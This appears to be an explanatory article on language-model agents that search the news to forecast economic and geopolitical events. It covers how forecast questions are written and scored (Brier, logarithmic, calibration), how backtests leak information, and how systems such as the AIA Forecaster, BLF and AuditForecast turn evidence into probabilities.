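# Language-model agents that search the news to forecast geopolitical and economic events, and how their forecasts are tested

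## Forecast questions, scores and the systems that answer them

A search-augmented forecasting agent is a program, built around a language model, that looks up news and data about an event whose outcome nobody yet knows and then states how likely the event is. These are mostly events that governments and companies already ask people to forecast, such as interest-rate decisions, growth figures, elections and ceasefires. Human forecasters are slow and expensive, and most give little explanation for their forecasts, so Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to automate the work in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*.

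A forecasting agent differs from software that only comments on the news because its output can be checked against the outcome and scored. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this test to decide which systems to include, and leaves out any that produce only commentary.

### What makes a question forecastable

A forecastable question names an event, a deadline, a source that will report the outcome, and a rule, written in advance, for determining the answer from that source. Applying the rule once the source has reported is called the question's resolution. "Will the British economy do well this summer?" is not forecastable in this sense, because two people could disagree about the answer even after the summer is over.

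*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) supplies the running example. Its question, which starts on 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The source is the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, which published the 0.6% on 14 May in *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026). The deadline is the next edition of that bulletin, due on 13 August. The ONS rounds growth to one decimal place, so Yes required at least 0.7%. The August edition reported 0.4%, so the question resolved No.

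The question would be ambiguous without the words "first estimate", because the ONS revises its growth figures. On 30 September, in *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026), it revised second-quarter growth to 0.5%, which still means the answer is No. Revisions to other quarters made more difference. Growth for the last quarter of 2025 was 0.2% in the May bulletin, 0.1% in the August one and zero by the end of September, so the answer to "Did the economy grow?" changed from yes to no between spring and autumn. According to the ONS, the first estimate differs from the final one three years later by an average of 0.27 percentage points, up or down, which is more than the 0.2 points between the August figure and the threshold.

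Forecasting platforms are websites, such as Metaculus, where members of the public submit probabilities. A question on these platforms usually also includes some background and the dates when it opened, when forecasts close and when it resolved. Halawi and colleagues give the example of a question on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. For the question to resolve Yes, the rocket only had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power by the deadline. It did so on 20 April, and the question resolved Yes ten days early, although the rocket broke up a few minutes into the flight.

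### The parts of a forecasting agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, based on the words so far. Its built-in knowledge stops at roughly the training cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, the training data contain nothing new. Developers publish this date to warn users where answers become unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the date is only a guideline, since it may cover the main body of training text but not material the developer added later.

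A model with a cutoff in early 2026 would not know how the British economy fared that spring. A search tool can supply this information by returning articles or data in response to a query. On 12 June, for instance, *UK GDP* (2026), an article on the local news site Caithness Business, reported the latest ONS figures, which showed that GDP fell 0.1% in April but grew 0.7% over the three months to April. Such figures are harder to interpret than to find. The 0.7% growth is weaker evidence for a Yes than it appears, because February and March belong to the first quarter and GDP fell in April, the only month of the three in the second quarter.

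The word "agent" refers to a model that takes such steps in a loop, as Xu and colleagues describe. The model selects an action, such as a search or a calculation, and the surrounding program, called the scaffold, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model gives a forecast. Systems can be more or less agentic in this sense, and the simplest is a model that answers at once without tools. The scaffold also supplies the prompts and search tools, sets the steps to follow and combines the answers if there are several. It can limit tool use as well, and Wang and colleagues allowed each model at most 100 tool calls per question. A forecasting score therefore measures the combined performance of a model and its scaffold.

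Every forecast also has a forecast date and can use only information published before then. The second quarter of 2026 was over by 1 July, but the question was still open because the ONS would not publish a total for another six weeks.

### What a forecast is not

In this field, a forecast is a probability attached to a resolvable question, or sometimes a set of probabilities over several answers or a range of numbers. A prediction without a probability, such as "Growth will slow", can turn out right or wrong, but a reader can't tell whether it was a hunch or a near-certainty. Counting right answers hides that difference too. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, describes an imaginary forecaster who says 51% for every event that then happens and 49% for every event that does not. This forecaster is on the correct side every time but gives a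 decision-maker almost no information.

A scenario describes one way the future might go, such as an energy shock followed by a recession. People use scenarios to prepare. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of the value of scenario planning comes from getting experts and decision-makers to think through the possibilities together. Nobody can score a scenario, because it includes no claim about how likely it is.

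A nowcast is closer to a forecast. It estimates an economic indicator for the current or just-ended period before the official release. For example, an economist might estimate on 1 July that second-quarter growth was 0.4%. To use that nowcast to answer the running question, the economist also needs to know the size of the likely error. If the errors in such estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, the chance of a published figure of 0.7% or more is roughly one in ten.

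Many nowcasts come from statistical forecasting, which fits a model to a long series of past values. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) contrast this with judgmental forecasting, where people weigh news, background knowledge and any available numbers. Statistical methods work well when there are many past observations and conditions are stable. For a ceasefire or a snap election, there may be no series to fit, so forecasters rely on judgment, and language-model agents mainly take over this judgmental work.

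### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. For one question it is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

(f − o)²

Over many questions the Brier score is the mean of these values, and lower is better. Here are two forecasts on the GDP question, beside the shrug of 0.5:

| Forecast of Yes | Score if Yes | Score if No |
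|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 0.4 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The answer was No, so the forecaster who gave 0.4 scored 0.16 and the one who gave 0.7 scored 0.49. This does not prove that 0.7 was an unreasonable forecast on 1 July, because events with a true chance of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. It takes many questions to tell bad luck from bad judgment.

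Squaring the error has a useful consequence: a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report exactly what they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance of Yes is p and reports f. With probability p the score will be (1 − f)², and with probability 1 − p it will be f². The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the reported forecast. The term before it is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than one's true belief worsens the expected score. A person who believes 0.4 expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 0.4, 0.33 from reporting 0.7 and 0.40 from reporting 0. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

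Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration over honesty. One is the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square. If a person believes the probability is p and reports f, the expected distance is p + f(1 − 2p). This is linear in f, so a report of 0 or 1 always minimizes it. A person who believes the probability is 0.4 has an expected distance of 0.48 if they report 0.4, but only 0.40 if they report 0.

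A Brier score is in squared units and means little to most readers. The Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues introduced, undoes the squaring and turns the scale round so that higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A Brier score of 0.0625 has a square root of 0.25, which gives an Index of 75. Perfect forecasts score 100, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50. A forecaster would get 75 by giving a 75% chance to everything that happened and a 25% chance to everything that did not, so the score does not mean that three-quarters of the answers were right. When forecasters answer the same questions, the Index ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. On a single question, however, it reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, and forecasters lose the incentive to report their true probabilities. Kučinskas and colleagues show that this distortion is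 already small with ten independent questions.

The logarithmic score, also strictly proper, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better. On the GDP question, the forecast of 0.4 gave No a probability of 0.6 and scores 0.51, while the forecast of 0.7 gave No only 0.3 and scores 1.20. The two measures differ most at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite logarithmic score if it happens.

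Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 0.7 on a hundred questions, about seventy should resolve Yes. Wang and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten equal bands of probability and comparing the average forecast in each band with the share of Yes outcomes there. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its band. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still show little skill. If 40% of all questions resolve Yes, answering 0.4 to every one gives perfect calibration but a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

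### People, markets and the two kinds of test

A score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. One benchmark is the superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Another is the prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract on the GDP question had traded at 0.30, that would have amounted to a crowd forecast of 30%.

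Forecasters can be tested live or by backtest. In a live test, nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasters answer. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but the results can take months or years to arrive. A backtest gives immediate results because it uses questions that have already resolved, and it restricts the forecaster to what was known at an earlier forecast date. Wang and colleagues used the GDP question this way, putting it to their models after the ONS figure was out and requiring them to answer as of 1 July. The constant risk in a backtest is leakage, which happens when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster.

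Political forecast scoring owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting checkable predictions from experts in the 1980s. His 2005 book reported that the experts did barely better than random guessing, in Harford's summary. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete in four forecasting tournaments, on questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports over a million forecasts from volunteers on the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the win to training, teamwork, better ways of combining forecasts and the grouping of the best people into elite teams. These people were the original superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's volunteers according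 to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. In 2022 Zou and colleagues tested language models on tournament questions with Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 questions and a news archive sorted by date. The best model got 65% of yes-or-no questions right, against 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing. In February 2024 Halawi and colleagues described a system that searched the news, reasoned over what it found and combined several forecasts. On 914 questions it had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.208 for the best model without search. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) pooled the answers of several models without search. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) came closer to today's agents, with one model directing others that could call outside data services and run simulations.

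## How a search-augmented agent turns news into a probability

A search-augmented agent has to find the few pieces of news relevant to a question and turn them into a probability. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system that did this in a fixed sequence of steps. Later systems let the model choose what to do next, but they still use most of the same steps.

### Finding the evidence

An agent often begins by splitting the question into smaller ones that are easier to look up. For the GDP question, it might ask how much the economy grew in April and what business surveys suggest about May and June. It then writes a search query for each, and the wording affects what the search returns. "UK monthly GDP April 2026" points a search engine towards a figure, while the full forecast question is more likely to bring up commentary.

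A search usually returns titles and short extracts, so the scaffold has to fetch the full text separately. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes an agent that keeps most of this text away from the forecasting model. Each search returns up to ten extracts, and the scaffold saves the full pages as files. The forecasting model picks the files that look worth reading, and a second, cheaper model extracts the facts relevant to the question, under instructions to add no analysis. This saves money and spares the forecasting model irrelevant text, but it also means that model doesn't see anything the summary omits.

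Some of the articles a search returns are outdated. For example, by 1 July, an article from May predicting strong second-quarter growth is out of date because its author had not seen the April figure that the ONS released in June. Filtering by publication date removes some of these articles, but it is unreliable because publishers often update a page without changing its date. This obscures the order of events in a live forecast and can reveal the outcome in a backtest.

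### Feeds and searches

An agent can also receive news without searching for it. RSS is a format for publishing a machine-readable list of a website's newest items, which a program can check every few minutes. GDELT is a free database that monitors news in more than 100 languages and adds new records every 15 minutes. Its software codes each article by who did what to whom and where, so a program can count the reported clashes in one province each week.

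Feeds can alert an agent to events it wasn't looking for. A newspaper's feed would carry news of a dock strike, for example, even if the agent had never searched for news about ports. But a feed covers only the outlets on its list, and an RSS feed holds only their latest items. A feed won't supply twenty years of growth rates or the wording of a resolution rule. GDELT also records news coverage rather than events themselves, so a war in a country with few reporters can look smaller than a protest in a capital city. Its software can also record an old battle as a new one when an article discusses it.

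A search can find almost anything, but only if the agent looks for it. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) saw this limit in an agent's share-price forecasts, which they examined in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. The agent searched for the company and tended to miss movements across its whole industry. Each piece of evidence for such a movement was easy to find, but the pieces were in different places, and no query about a single company would gather them all. Using a feed to notice developments and a search to follow them up covers some of the gaps in both.

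### One wire story, many reprints

News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their reports to other outlets, so one report can appear on hundreds of websites, often under different headlines and with small changes to the text. An agent that searches for the subject may get back ten pages that look like separate sources but all repeat the same report.

An agent that treats copies of one report as separate evidence moves its forecast too far. The error is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. A forecaster updates on a piece of evidence by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is Yes divided by its probability if the answer is No. Suppose an agent starts at 30% on the GDP question and finds a report that is half as likely if the answer is Yes as if it is No. The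 odds fall from 0.43 to 0.21, a probability of about 18%. If the agent finds the same report on five websites and treats each copy as new, it halves the odds five times and ends up near 1%.

A program can easily delete identical texts, but rewritten copies are harder to catch because the agent has to trace the claim back to whoever first made it. Every article about April's GDP relies on one ONS release, however much original writing surrounds the number. Two newspapers with separate sources inside the same peace talks provide more than one origin for a claim, though both sources might be repeating one government's line.

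### From evidence to a number

Forecasters usually start from a base rate. For the GDP question, that could be the share of past quarters in which the first estimate reached 0.7%. Murphy's system answers one class of question with little else. These questions ask whether a French weather station will be warmer on some future date than on the forecast date. The program collects about 270 readings from within ten days of the same point in earlier years and calculates

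(readings above the current temperature + 1) / (all readings + 2)

If 54 of 270 past readings were higher, the forecast is 55/272, or about 20%. Adding 1 to the count and 2 to the total keeps the forecast from being exactly 0 or 1. This calculation doesn't use the language model, because Murphy found that the model did poorly with the raw temperature series.

Political events rarely have 270 comparable cases, and someone has to choose what counts as comparable. Even for GDP, including the pandemic's large swings would change the base rate. The agent then adjusts the base rate for the details of this case, such as the fall in output in April. Most agents make this adjustment in prose, and its size is a judgment.

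Two runs of the same agent can differ a good deal, because they search for different things and because the model's output is partly random. Averaging several runs helps for a simple mathematical reason. For any set of forecasts on one question,

average Brier score of the runs = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose one run gives 0.2 on the GDP question, another gives 0.6, and the answer is No. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while the average forecast of 0.4 scores 0.16. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts and would be the same if the answer were Yes. The average can still score worse than the best run, but nobody knows beforehand which run that will be.

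### The fixed pipeline of 2024

Halawi and colleagues' program ran its steps in a fixed order. A language model wrote search queries, partly by dividing the question into sub-questions, and the program sent them to two news services. GPT-3.5, a cheap model, rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words. The program dropped the low-rated articles, had GPT-3.5 summarise the rest, and passed the most relevant summaries to GPT-4 and to a version of GPT-4 with extra training on forecasting. It then combined several forecasts from both models using a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of outliers.

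In this design the model writes all its queries before it reads any articles, so if an article mentions a survey due the following week, the model cannot search for it. Other early attempts at search were discouraging too. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes 2024 results from the team behind ForecastBench, a large benchmark with questions from prediction markets and public datasets. The team got its best result from a model that did not search, and adding search made the forecasts worse.

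### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater thought earlier systems were held back by how they searched. Their AIA Forecaster runs ten independent agents on OpenAI's o3 model. Each agent decides whether to search and what to search for, and can base each query on earlier results. It then returns a probability with its reasoning. A supervisor agent reads the reasoning of all ten, looks for disagreements, for instance over a base rate, and runs more searches to settle them. It then produces a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. If the rating is high, the system uses the new forecast. Otherwise it uses the plain average of the ten. A formula then adjusts the result.

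The ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part at a time, mostly use a backtest of 498 ForecastBench questions. With the supervisor and the formula switched off, the system had a Brier score of 0.1230 without search. Three queries written in advance, roughly the older method, lowered the score to 0.1217 on the weaker of two commercial search services and 0.1174 on the better one. When the agents chose their own queries, the scores were 0.1182 and 0.1140, respectively. Switching to the better service therefore lowered the score by about 0.004, and letting the agents choose their queries lowered it by about 0.003, although the best version could also draw on the firm's own news archive.

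Alur and colleagues offer a second reason why earlier researchers saw little benefit from search, which is that they often put the market price in the prompt, and a price already reflects the news. The results from Alur and colleagues only weakly support this explanation, because search improved the score nearly as much when the model had the price as when it didn't. On the ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085 without the price and from 0.103 to 0.075 with it.

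Leakage can make search look more useful than it is in a backtest, so the live test is stronger evidence. In August 2025 the team ran the system on open prediction-market questions for a week, with and without search, and hid the market prices from it. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The score without search is much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, so the system must often have been confidently wrong. The sample is small. Markets that close within days also probably depend more than most on very recent news, so the gap is likely to be smaller on slower questions.

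The table gives the scores for different ways of turning ten forecasts into one, before the final formula.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model selects the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that can search | 0.1125 |

Two of the three methods that let a language model decide the final forecast did worse than simple averaging. Alur and colleagues saw in the models' reasoning that they gave too much weight to outliers. The model that had to select the best forecast chose one of the three worst on 7% of questions. The third method, the supervisor, did better than the mean because it could gather new evidence, but only by 0.0015. On a separate set of 1,610 forecasts, averaging five runs instead of one improved the score sharply,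 while increasing the number from five to fifteen improved it only slightly.

#### Pushing timid probabilities outward

The last step addresses forecasts that are too close to 0.5. Alur and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training on human feedback, and found that changing the prompt did little to reduce it. In one of their examples, a swimming world record had stood for 14 years. The model put the record's chance of surviving any random week above 99%, then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unlikely events. Another example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, and it did rise, but the forecast may have been right because such an index rises in about 61% of months.

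The correction is a form of Platt scaling, a standard way of adjusting probabilities. If p is the forecast, the corrected forecast is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3 ≈ 1.73

This is the same as multiplying the log odds by 1.73. For a forecast of 0.7, pᵃ is 0.539 and (1 − p)ᵃ is 0.124, so the result is 0.539 / 0.663, or about 0.81. A forecast of 0.4 becomes 0.33, and 0.5 does not change. On the GDP question, which resolved No, the correction would have improved the Brier score of the 0.4 forecast from 0.16 to 0.11 and worsened that of the 0.7 forecast from 0.49 to 0.66. The correction helps only if the forecasts are on the right side of 0.5 often enough.

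They usually were on the 498 questions. The formula lowered the plain average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than the supervisor's. It is unclear how much the supervisor adds after the correction, because Alur and colleagues report 0.1076 both for the complete system and, elsewhere, for the corrected average.

The value √3 comes from a theoretical paper on combining experts' opinions, and the team adopted it to avoid tuning the exponent to the benchmark. It scored better than a correction learned from the 2024 dataset of Halawi and colleagues, which scored 0.1104, so a correction fitted to one set of questions may not suit the next. Human forecasts can also be too cautious. The same formula improved the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, for whom the best exponent was 1.72. A common explanation is that each member of a group knows only part of the evidence,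 so the combined forecast should be more extreme than the individual ones.

### A belief state revised after each search

Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), keeps a short written record, called a belief state, of its current probability, its level of confidence, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. In an example about the share price of NextEra Energy, the evidence for a rise included an upward trend since August, while the evidence against included a statistical estimate of 41% and a flat price over the last ten days of October. The open questions included the date of the company's next earnings report.

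After every search or other tool call, the model writes a single response that gives a new belief state, explains why the probability has changed and picks the next action. Earlier search results stay in the model's input, so the belief state adds notes to the evidence without replacing it. The model has at most ten steps. Its final probability must lie between 5% and 95%, which limits the damage from a confident mistake.

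One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. In one trial, the agent started at 50% and dropped to 5% after its first search, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then jumped to 65% when it found that President Trump had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 65% through several inconclusive searches. Near the end, it discovered that WorldAtlas uses static map images, reasoned that such sites take one to three years to update, and submitted 28%. The answer was No. In four other trials on the same question, the agent did not identify the static maps as a reason for delay.

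#### Combining the trials

BLF runs five independent trials per question. In the main comparison with other systems, it averages their log-odds, which preserves extreme forecasts better than averaging the probabilities. This also reduces the effect of a failed trial, which counts as 0.5. If four trials give 0.95 and one fails, averaging the probabilities gives 0.86, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.91. But in the revised version of the paper, averaging the log-odds did not consistently beat averaging the probabilities.

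Murphy also tried a more elaborate rule:

combined log-odds = α × (mean log-odds of the trials) + (1 − α) × (log-odds of the starting estimate)

The starting estimate is the market price or the base rate, or 0.5 if there is neither. The more the trials disagree, the lower the weight α and the less they move the forecast. When Murphy fitted the settings to ForecastBench data, the result was α = 1, which ignores the starting estimate, so simple averaging was again hard to improve on.

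The final correction resembles the AIA Forecaster's, except that BLF learns its numbers from past questions and adds a separate shift for each source of questions:

corrected log-odds = a × (log-odds) + b + shift for the source

The shifts matter because question sources differ so much. ForecastBench includes questions on whether conflict in a country will rise to more than ten times its usual level. None of the 20 in Murphy's sample resolved Yes, and a forecast near zero is right for them. Applying one correction to all sources could move such forecasts towards 50%.

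#### What the parts of BLF contribute

The backtest of BLF used 400 ForecastBench questions from two dates in autumn 2025, with several filters against leakage. Scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better. A baseline with no language model, which predicted the market price where there was one and the base rate elsewhere, scored 69.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.6 when it saw the same starting estimates and answered immediately, without search or tools. The complete BLF system with the same model scored 73.3.

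Search, the belief state and everything else together added less than 3 points to the score of a model that already had a good starting estimate. Wording made a bigger difference, as the score of the model without search fell from 70.6 to 65.3 when Murphy replaced its prompt with the one Halawi and colleagues had used. On share prices, every method performed about as well as guessing.

An earlier version of the paper compared BLF with an agent that searched in a similar loop but accumulated its results instead of keeping a belief state. Both agents used the final correction and saw market prices. BLF raised the score from 70.9 to 73.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 65.8 to 72.0 with Kimi K2.5, a cheaper Chinese model. These gains reflect the combined effect of the belief state and the rule for combining trials. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Murphy found no statistically significant gain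 from the full set of additions. The benefit was largest on market questions, which take several rounds of searching. On questions about data series, one call to the right tool often supplies most of what an agent needs. In the revised version, Murphy tested the belief state alone, with plain averaging and no correction, and again found gains on market questions for two Gemini models.

The correction mattered most for the weakest model. Kimi's ordinary agent trailed Gemini's by about 12 points before the correction and about 5 after it. For the complete system with Gemini, the first version of the paper reports a gain of 2.3 points, but that version calculated the Index question by question. This is equivalent to averaging the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration and so may overstate the value of bolder forecasts. Murphy also warns that the learned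 corrections may look better than they are, because many ForecastBench questions are about the same series at several future dates, and the method could learn from one date and be tested on another.

#### Explicit Bayesian updating did worse

In BLF, the model reads the new evidence and writes down a new probability. Despite the system's name, it does no Bayesian arithmetic, and Murphy says explicitly that nothing forces the new probability to obey Bayes' rule. The obvious improvement would be to estimate a likelihood ratio for each search result and have the program do the multiplication.

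Murphy tried this on a fixed set of recorded searches, so that it had the same evidence as BLF's informal method. A prompt told the model to assume that the answer was Yes and rate from 0 to 10 how typical the new evidence would be, then to do the same assuming No. The program used the two ratings to update the odds. Every variant was less accurate than BLF's method, though Murphy calls the results preliminary.

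Overlapping evidence is a likely cause. Successive searches on one subject keep turning up the same facts, so multiplying the ratios counts those facts more than once, as in the wire-story mistake. Some variants showed the model what it had already found and told it to judge only what was new, but they also fell short. A model may also be poor at judging how typical a news report would be if the answer were Yes. Murphy cites related work by Schoenegger and colleagues, who tested 38 prompts and found that those asking for explicit Bayesian reasoning made forecasts worse.

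### Reasoning or retelling the news

Cao and colleagues doubt that most agents reason their way to a probability. They say a typical agent lists points for and against, weighs them in prose, and then adds a number without calculating it from that weighing, a process they call "narrative aggregation".

The WorldAtlas example suggests that the criticism applies more to the agent's final number than to the argument leading up to it. The agent inferred that the site would probably be slow to change because it uses static images, and lowered its forecast accordingly. But nothing in the trace explains why the answer was 28% and not 15%.

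Their remedy, AuditForecast, makes the agent show its working. The agent first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question, commits to it, and then searches for the inputs the model needs. Code calculates a base probability from these. Next, the agent looks for relevant factors that the model leaves out. It checks that each one really is missing from the base probability, and merges or drops factors that share a cause. Each remaining factor gets a multiplier, above 1 if it favours Yes and below 1 if it favours No, and the program calculates

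final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

On the GDP question, the base probability could come from a nowcast. With an estimate of 0.4% and the error assumed earlier, the chance of a published figure of 0.7% or more was about 10%, or odds of 0.111. The agent must not count April's weak figure again, because the nowcast already includes it. If the agent finds a strong business survey that the nowcast ignored and gives it a multiplier of 1.5, and also finds a transport strike and gives it a multiplier of 0.8, the odds become 0.133 and the forecast about 12%. A reader who thinks the survey deserves a smaller multiplier can change it and recalculate the forecast.

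Cao and colleagues tested the method live on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, with 831 questions for the two GPT models and 709 for Gemini. They compared it with an ordinary agent that searched and reasoned in a loop. The table gives Brier scores. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, and FutureX is a benchmark that draws on several sources.

| Model | Questions from | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
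|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4 | FutureX | 0.127 | 0.092 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | FutureX | 0.122 | 0.121 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |
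| Gemini 3 Flash | FutureX | 0.167 | 0.132 | – |

AuditForecast won all nine comparisons with the ordinary agent. Both agents beat the market price in all three Polymarket tests, so those prices may have been easy to beat. On 142 Polymarket questions, AuditForecast did better than three "deep research" agents, which read far more pages and cost more per question.

The results are limited evidence about forecasting from political news, because the Polymarket questions were about shares, cryptocurrencies and sport, and the Kalshi questions about finance, entertainment and sport. Financial questions suit the method because there are standard formulas for the chance that a price will cross a threshold. On 369 questions of this type, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding factors drawn from news improved this only to 0.0938, so most of the skill came from choosing a good formula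 and feeding it the right data. Sport has no such formula, and on Polymarket's sports questions GPT-5.4 scored 0.252 with the new method and 0.254 without it, no better than always forecasting 0.5. There is no standard formula for the chance of a ceasefire either, and nobody has shown that the method helps with such questions.

Each part of the design appeared to help in separate ablations on 37 questions. The full method scored 0.0764 (lower is better), compared with 0.0815 when the model weighed the same factors in prose and 0.0824 without the check for factors that share a cause. Choosing the quantitative model before searching also cut the number of searches per question from 24 to 12. With so few questions, a few different outcomes could reverse these score differences.

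Murphy's experiment and AuditForecast both multiply odds by ratios that a language model has estimated, yet their results seem to conflict. Murphy's experiment applied a ratio after every search, whereas AuditForecast uses a short list of factors from which the agent has tried to remove overlaps. They were also tested on different questions. Multiplication may work when the factors are few and distinct, and fail when a program applies it to every page a search returns.

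AuditForecast records each factor behind a forecast, so the factors can be checked once the outcome is known. For GPT-5.4's forecasts of share prices, another language model rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. Most errors in size were exaggerations. The judging model had access to the outcomes, so its ratings reflect some hindsight. The most telling failure was in the forecasts for 22 April 2026, when news about a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rise in the market. The agent's search summaries often mentioned the ceasefire, but only about half of the forecasts included it as a factor.

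## From news to testable claims about economic indicators

To turn news of higher petrol prices into a forecast, an agent has to work out which published figure should change, by how much and by when. The result is an economic hypothesis, which has five parts: an indicator, a direction or size of change, a mechanism that links the news to the indicator, a horizon, and a result that would count against the hypothesis. "Higher petrol prices will push June's rise in consumer prices, due out in mid-July, to at least 0.3%" has all five parts, the last being a figure of 0.2% or less. A market comment such as "Inflation fears weighed on shares today" has a mechanism, but no later figure could contradict it.

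A correlation found afterwards can be mistaken for a hypothesis because it comes with real data. In *From News to Forecast*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a system in which an agent reviews each forecast and searches for news that the forecast should have used. For one forecast of the Australian dollar, the agent chose a Saudi pledge to reach net-zero emissions by 2060, although the forecast had no error to explain. For another, it chose the launch of Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign. With thousands of articles to choose from, an agent can nearly always find one that fits. Its explanation becomes a hypothesis only when the agent applies it to a period whose outcome it hasn't seen.

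A hypothesis that names a precise mechanism can be proved wrong in more ways. *Parsing the Pulse* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to sort *Wall Street Journal* articles by whether they point to higher or lower growth and inflation, and by what is driving the change. Demand drivers push growth and inflation in the same direction, and supply drivers push them in opposite directions. For example, petrol prices might rise because people are driving more or because a refinery has closed. Both raise inflation, but the first goes with stronger growth and the second with weaker growth, so an agent that commits to one explanation can be tested on growth as well as inflation. The paper warns that news may track official data closely because journalists are writing about those data. An article that repeats last month's inflation figure is poor evidence about this month's.

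### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose petrol has risen 5% over the month and makes up 3% of the consumer price index (CPI). Its contribution to the index is

5% × 0.03 = 0.15 percentage points

If everything else in the index is on course to add 0.17 points, the estimate for the month is a rise of 0.32%.

The question is whether the published figure will be 0.4% or more. The statistics agency rounds to one decimal place, so the rise before rounding has to be at least 0.35%. If the errors in past estimates of this kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points, that threshold is (0.35 − 0.32) / 0.08 = 0.375 standard deviations above the estimate of 0.32%, and the chance of reaching it is about 35%. The chance of a published 0.3% is about 46%, and the chance of 0.2% or less is about 19%.

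With flat petrol prices, the estimate would have been 0.17% and the chance of a published 0.4% only about 1%. The petrol news raises that chance to 35%, so No is still the likelier answer. The forecast is also sensitive to the part of the index that made no headlines. Raising the underlying estimate from 0.17% to 0.20% lifts the chance from 35% to 50%.

Agents do not always carry such a calculation through to their forecast. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,078 short explanations that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave for its estimates of US indicators. Only 9% included explicit arithmetic. The researchers recomputed 652 of the calculations and found that 93% were correct. But when an explanation contained both a checked calculation and a forecast, the calculated result differed from the forecast about 70% of the time. Some of these differences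 are justified, for example when the calculation covers the previous period.

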